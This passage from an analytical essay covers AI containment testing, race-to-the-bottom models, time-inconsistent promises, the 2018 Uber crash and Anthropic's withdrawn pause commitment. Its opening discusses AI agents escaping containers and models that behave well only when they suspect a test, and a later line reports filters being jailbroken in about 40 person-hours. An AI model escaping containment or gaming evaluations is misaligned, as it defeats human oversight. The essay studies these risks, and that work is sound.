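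Developers could also put successive models into one unchanged container and measure how long each takes to get out. If that time fell sharply with each new model, it would suggest that defenders were falling behind, even if every flaw had a fix. A run of future incidents caused by wrong settings and switched-off monitors would also support the engineering reading, while escapes from correctly configured containers with everything switched on would support the other reading.

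The results would have to include how much useful work the agents could still do. If a container holds only after developers have removed the package service, web access and most of the tools, that supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a safe AI would be useless. If agents can do nearly all their normal work inside a container that holds, the claim is wrong for models at this level. It could still be right for a superintelligence, so the trend across models would be more informative than any single result.

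A count of reported incidents would be a poor substitute for these tests, because it would fall if containment improved but also if agents became better at going unnoticed. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The tests have a similar weakness if models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Testers would need to compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, and to hide known flaws in some containers to see whether the model uses them. If a model leaves those flaws alone only when it suspects a test, its good record is very little evidence that the container is secure.

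## Why developers may switch off their own restraints

Testing AI containment is of little use if the developer later switches it off. OpenAI and the British institute both had ordinary reasons for leaving safeguards off in their July 2026 tests. A developer may also drop a restraint because a competitor is catching up, because an old promise has become burdensome, or because relaxing restraints earlier did no harm.

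### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each of n competing teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

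The number µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. If µ is small, skimping can easily decide the race.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

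In the simplest case, the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They are all in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The team gains εse/µ.
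- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team loses ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

se/µ = 1/n

s = µ/(ne)

This is Armstrong and colleagues' result. If µ/(ne) is greater than 1, s is 1, because a team can't be more than completely safe.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Everyone would be better off if all the teams took full precautions. With two teams, each would then have a 50% chance of building a working AI, instead of 25%. But either team could then improve its own chances by cutting its precautions slightly, and the other would have reason to do the same.

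Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety (s = 1), and teams in a five-team race choose s = 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

Their most surprising finding is that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with e = 1.

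| Teams and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose its level of safety as if its capability were average. If it learns that it is weak, it has more reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful when it is far ahead, but it cuts safety when the runner-up is close. In this model, having no information is never less safe than having private or public information, although public information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low.

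These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single finish line, each unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, and every team chooses once and can't react to what the others do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model also leaves every team with nothing. But in the baseline model of *To regulate or not* (2019), only the developer that ignores safety bears the risk, so a careful developer can survive a rival's accident.

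*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the threat of a shared disaster, however large, doesn't make everyone stop. A company that expects its rival to continue regardless may suffer the disaster even if it stops, so the size of the disaster gives it little reason to let the rival win.

### When rivals can hold back together

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, give a more hopeful account. They doubt that being first is always worth much, since a company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also think AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line.

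When being first does bring an advantage, they treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer to be careful but not alone. They name five conditions that make cooperation easier: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for a company that exploits a careful rival, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

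A small example shows how these fit together. The numbers are invented, and they give one company's payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company hurries | 8 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and hurrying is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Being careful is better when p is above one half, so the company's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If being careful alone is worth 3 instead of 2, p only has to be above one third. But if hurrying while the rival is careful is worth 12 instead of 8, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, but both end up with 4 when they could have had 10.

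People who disagree about racing often disagree about which of these situations the companies are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racers overestimate the prize and make their opponents more likely to race. Some company leaders have also spoken as if trust were the obstacle. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He was in effect claiming that the 2 in the table is not far below the 4.

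*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that developers choose only once. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, measured as a share of the fastest possible AI development. Once the leading AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit. Each firm's progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

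Let λ be the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race, adjusted for the way the danger grows. The result depends on two limits:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.
- Between the two limits, both are stable.

In one example, g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. If two firms start level and keep pace with safety research, each gets a payoff of 0.400. If both race, each gets 0.345, so both do better if both hold back. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too.

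Information has a different effect here than in the 2013 model. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. With the same numbers and a constant λ, keeping an agreement to go slowly is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival finds out at once and races in response, but almost 0.417 if the rival takes very long to find out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would make restraint easier to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't respond to each other, so they learn only how close the race is. When firms can respond, the same knowledge lets each make its restraint depend on the other's.

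Transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can't start again once they stop, and neither is sure that the other would ever stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem.

The condition for restraint is harder to meet outside these models. Both firms in the models know how great the danger is, but real developers disagree about it, and one that believes λ is low will see no reason to slow down. Companies that have not yet entered the race may also have to show restraint. ABC News lists further obstacles to the slowdown that AI leaders called for in September, including competition with China, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

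### Promises that get more expensive to keep

A company with no competitors might still break a safety promise. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how people can choose the best plan and later want to abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Economists call this time inconsistency. One of their examples is a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, it will prefer to protect them, so people who expect this will build there anyway.

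A promise to delay a dangerous model can fail in the same way. The company makes the promise early, when a delay would do it little harm and it benefits greatly from looking trustworthy. By the time the promise applies, the company has already received most of that benefit, and keeping the promise would mean holding back a model that is ready to sell.

A promise is time-inconsistent if its maker could have predicted from the start that they would want to break it. A change of plan isn't always a sign of this, since a company may drop a test because it has learned that the test is useless.

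For a company that weighs only costs and benefits, the condition for keeping a promise is simple. Let G be what it gains by breaking the promise, q the probability that outsiders find out, and L what it loses if they do, including fines, customers and staff. It will keep the promise only if

qL > G

Suppose a company promises a three-month delay whenever a model fails a safety test. At first, skipping the delay would gain the company $100 million, but there is a 60% chance that outsiders would find out, which would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of breaking the promise is therefore $600 million, so the promise is credible. Now suppose the company grows so fast that the gain triples every year while the expected cost stays the same. After one year the gain is $300 million, and the promise still holds. After two years the gain is $900 million, which exceeds the expected cost, so the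 promise fails even if the company is as honest as it was at the start.

Better monitoring would help for a while. If the chance of discovery rose to 95%, the expected cost of breaking the promise would be $950 million, which is enough to deter a developer in the second year but not in the third, when the gain is $2.7 billion. A promise with a fixed penalty is therefore likely to fail in a fast-growing industry unless somebody keeps raising the penalty.

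The calculation leaves out conscience, which can stop people from breaking a promise even when nobody would find out. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies have leaders and employees who care about the effects of their products. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies pursue only profit, but they warn that treating companies that way can make it come true. However, a company can rely on conscience only while the people who have it remain in charge.

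The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own future choices. In one of his examples, a kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim sincerely promises silence, but both know that he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper can expose him if he talks. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to give somebody else the power to hurt it if it breaks its word.

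Rivals can sometimes hold each other to their restraints by punishing a breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the danger is not too high, two firms can hold back permanently only if doing so leaves each at least as well off as racing. In that case, each can deter the other by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. A company's promise to the public lacks this protection unless customers, courts or staff will punish a breach.

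A promise to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold can also discourage a company from checking whether it has, because a pause would be expensive. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this as one reason for withdrawing its pause commitment, along with the fear of falling behind. In the formula, such a promise lowers q, because if there are no test results, outsiders can't notice the company ignoring a dangerous one.

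### When nothing has gone wrong so far

A rule can weaken without anyone deciding to break it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*. On several flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design didn't allow for such damage. The shuttle came back safely each time, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed, and seven people died. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly believed they were following the rules.

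Each step in such a process can look reasonable because the last one did no harm, but a safe record under the old rule is weak evidence about the risk under the next one. Suppose a restraint keeps the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 per run. After every 100 safe runs, the team relaxes it a little, and each relaxation doubles the risk. The team has about a 53% chance of getting through five relaxations and 600 runs without an accident. If it does, the risk per run is by then 32 times what it was at the start, and the team can cite its perfect record in favour of a sixth relaxation. If it goes ahead, the chance of an accident in the next 100 runs is about 47%.

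The risk can also grow while the rule stays the same, if the AI it restrains becomes more capable. This happened in the British AI Security Institute's tests, where staff made a decision about internet access for weaker models and kept it for stronger ones.

### Uber's test car in 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had started with several layers of protection against such a crash and that Uber had removed or weakened most of them.

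The car was a Volvo XC90, which came with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system if both sent commands.

Uber had also limited its own software. If avoiding a collision would take very hard or sudden braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the danger then remained, the car braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. Emergency braking was disabled "to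 reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary report as described by the Los Angeles Times (2018).

That left the operator as the remaining safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. Managers seldom checked the video from cameras pointed at the operators, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

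The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movements. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the one-second delay then began, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

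Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. But a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably.

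The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, who called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions". Each decision made sense if the remaining protections worked. Uber could switch off Volvo's automatic braking if its own software could brake, and hold back that software if the operator was watching. It ended up relying on one person to make up for every missing protection, just as it gave that person more to do. Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan, so probably nobody was responsible for assessing the combined risk of these decisions.

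The case only partly fits Vaughan's idea. The NTSB didn't find that Uber removed the missing layers because of its safety record, and the reasons Uber gave were about engineering and running more cars. Still, that record could easily make the layers seem unnecessary, since Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and most of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved another vehicle hitting the test car. The operator's behaviour is a better example. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of trusting automation too much.

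Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When tests resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. It had also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It had returned a second person to each car, installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

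The technical reasons for switching off Volvo's systems were therefore real, but Uber dealt with them in nine months once it had to. It is less clear how far the fear of false alarms justified the delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing it, but by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 in Tempe.

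## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

Anthropic loosened its main restraint openly, whereas Uber weakened its safeguards through engineering decisions that few outsiders knew about. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 and published its reasons. This is probably the best-documented test of a voluntary restraint in AI, because every version of the policy is public and staff and critics argued about the change under their own names.

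### The promise of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It grouped models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

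Each level had its own safeguards, some for training a model and others for releasing it. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

To avoid overshooting a level, Anthropic would test a model every time its effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make the model dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could therefore reach at most about two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. If a model had already crossed into the next level, the company would lock away its weights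 and consider deleting them.

To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic wrote that it would not be acceptable to have a dangerous model just because other companies did. It allowed for a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental.

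### A wider exception and looser tests

In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0. According to GovAI, the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the US government for regulation. One careless competitor could be enough to trigger the exception, which was close to the excuse Anthropic had ruled out a year earlier.

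GovAI found this clause in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was still described on its opening page as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the May 2025 version repeated the phrase. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was firmer than it was.

The tests became less rigid too. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold safety margin because Anthropic had concluded that nobody could yet measure it with confidence. Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, arguing, for example, that the few employees capable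 of stealing a model did not much affect the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique in his AI newsletter, writes that the requirements changed somewhat "when inconvenient".

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

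| Danger threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI could help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Meet the same standard against well-resourced attackers |
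| AI has the access and ability to sabotage important work | Report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Argue convincingly that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| AI could automate or greatly speed up top-level research | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, test alignment and publish the findings | Argue convincingly that neither hostile states, malicious insiders nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

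The two plans differ most on security. For the second and fourth thresholds, the industry should probably reach Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. That level would protect a model's weights against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic had previously presented security of this kind as its own commitment. The company gave up promises about future models but, as GovAI points out, did not lower any safeguard already in place.

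In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. It has to describe the risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Under version 3.0, outside review was required only if a report both covered a model that could automate or greatly speed up top-level research and left out important information.

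Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments". By April 2, it had met two of them by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a research project is much easier than succeeding at it, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

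### When Anthropic would still have to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the remaining promises to delay, all of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue convincingly that the catastrophic risk is contained, though it can stop waiting if it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a convincing safety argument, Anthropic will match their standard, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

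None of this requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic worries about most. The condition that every competitor be careful is also hard to meet. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only about 41% of the time, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one.

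Later versions have not restored the promise. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The original threshold was a model that could significantly help an expert team. The new one, which looks harder to reach, is a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

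In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This describes an attitude, which Anthropic could hold without ever pausing. By this version the company had also narrowed access to completely unredacted Risk Reports from staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees. Other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version.

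### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic changed the policy through its board, as the rules allowed, and withdrew the promise before it required a pause. Nobody in this dispute has shown that the company went ahead with a model after the old policy had required it to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky concedes more in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for this. But he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal, and METR's first post about responsible scaling policies suggested an exception for cases where careless developers raced ahead. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and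 led the work on version 3.0. He is also married to Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in the company.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied beneath the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company against changing its mind later. In one exchange on record, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, responded to a complaint that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. He called such complaints "exceedingly lazy" and quoted the pause commitment. After version 3.0, Hubinger said that he had only been describing the text and had not claimed that it would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

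Mowshowitz quotes another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who thinks the Hubinger exchange is a bad example but accepts much of the complaint. Thomas says that in 2023 and 2024 many staff made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

It is less clear how many people relied on the promise. One critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on it, and Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early advocate of these policies from outside the company wrote that Anthropic's made a pause more likely if it could not put key protections in place quickly enough. The advocate also warned that voluntary policies were no substitute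 for regulation, so at least this supporter did not treat a pause as guaranteed.

The wording of version 1.0 supports the critics. Karnofsky says Anthropic always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes version 2.0 well, but the exception in the 2023 version covered a much more extreme case than ordinary competition. Anthropic's right to amend the promise did not make it meaningless, particularly since the company had told people to expect incremental amendments. In the everyday sense, Anthropic broke its promise to anyone who had relied on version 1.0.

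People who joined or supported the company after October 2024 have a weaker complaint, because they could have known from the wider exception that the promise depended on what competitors did. But that exception applied only once another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas version 3.0, as Mowshowitz points out, allows Anthropic to cross first.

### Whether it was right to change the policy

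Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, even though doing so broke a promise. He calls the old policy obviously unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable. Mowshowitz thinks announcing the change early was more honest than quietly breaking the promise later.

Anthropic mainly blames a collective action problem for the withdrawal. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

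This explains why Anthropic would want an exception for careless competitors, but it already had one. Karnofsky gives two reasons for not relying on it. Staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans, one of them aimed at standards that nobody expected to meet. And using the exception at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could scrap such promises once keeping them became inconvenient. GovAI adds that the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. These are good reasons to rewrite the exception, but they don't explain why Anthropic couldn't have promised, for example, to pause unless a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model.

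Karnofsky's other arguments would also count against that promise. He argues, for example, that rigid thresholds distort the judgement of the people who decide whether a model has crossed them. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

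There was room for such pressure to matter. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misalignment, which is much less burdensome than a pause. The temptation to decide that a threshold had not been crossed would have been greater if crossing it could have led to a pause.

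Removing the penalty for an unwelcome finding should make Anthropic's reports more candid. But the pressure Karnofsky describes also came from Anthropic judging its own models. Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of its models helping someone make biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. According to Anthropic, more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this zone would appear to be raising a false alarm,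 and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

This is a serious objection to any promise that triggers a pause automatically. However, a precautionary rule is meant to prompt action before the evidence is conclusive. If the evidence always arrives after the next model, a company that waits for it will never pause. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries about "frog-boiling", in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. The *Challenger* engineers similarly got used to damaged seals.

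Finally, Karnofsky argues that a goal motivates people only if they can reach it. The ASL-3 goals were achievable, and he credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on filters against weapons-related requests. But Habryka guessed that a determined person could get past any model's safeguards in about ten hours. A researcher who had found a way past the filters for biological questions replied that it took around 40 person-hours and that the flaw was later fixed.

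Most people, however, understood the higher levels to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. RAND describes its top level of security as "currently not possible". Habryka says that he repeatedly warned Anthropic staff about this and that they dismissed him. If so, the company could have foreseen in 2023 that it would later want to break its promise, and withdrawing it looks less like a response to new information.

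Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, first reacted rather negatively, mainly because withdrawing the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of internal models, and found the Roadmap easier to check than the old policy's vaguely defined higher levels.

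They still worry that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will attract less attention than a pause would, that Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own work, and that other companies may weaken their promises without adding any transparency. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and they point to further promises Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals.

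Their verdict depends partly on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If the old promise had even a 20% chance of producing a pause at a dangerous moment, the new reports would have to achieve a lot to make up for losing it. Nobody can now find out what that chance was. On the evidence, Anthropic was right to replace unreachable targets and badly defined thresholds, but it has not shown that it needed to give up every promise to pause that did not depend on what its competitors did.

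### What the change predicts about later promises

Anthropic kept the part of its policy that was manageable and dropped the part that might have forced it to stop. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out the danger, and it describes their cost as reasonable. This is one company and one policy, but the pattern is what the theory of credible commitment predicts when the sacrifice needed to keep a promise grows faster than the penalty for breaking it. Promises to publish reports or maintain existing filters are therefore likely to last longer than promises to give up a lead.

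Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, similar promises by other companies were already unlikely to be kept, and Anthropic was only the first to admit it. But Anthropic may have made his prediction come true by giving competitors a reason to drop promises they would otherwise have kept.

The old promise slowed Anthropic a little when it wanted to change its policy. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and the process, which he calls very long and effortful, took a year. He wants future changes to be somewhat easier. Critics have less to hold a company to when it announces only intentions. Mowshowitz objects that public anger over broken promises was the main thing enforcing them, and that Karnofsky treats this anger as a reason to make fewer promises.

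Mowshowitz now expects more from AI companies that take a stand immediately than from those that promise to take one later. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

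## How other safety promises have fared under pressure

Anthropic's pause commitment is only one case, so it can't show how often AI companies keep their promises. Researchers have tried to measure this by scoring many companies.

### Scoring many companies together

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft and publish safety reports. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed about 76% of the time and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

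The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did best at marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can trace them, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no such models and passed automatically. They did worst at protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero for this, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the scores of the individual companies fit the lower one.)

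All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, and only Google and Inflection met the indicator for empowering their trust and safety teams. Companies seem most reliable about promises that help them sell their products.

A low score may only mean that a company didn't publish what it did. A company that kept every promise but documented only half of them would score 50%, which was the median. Companies also have a good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, since the description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues sometimes scored companies too generously, because they gave credit for any step that fitted a vague promise. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption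 on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, whether or not they promised them. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ in the category for preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds people.

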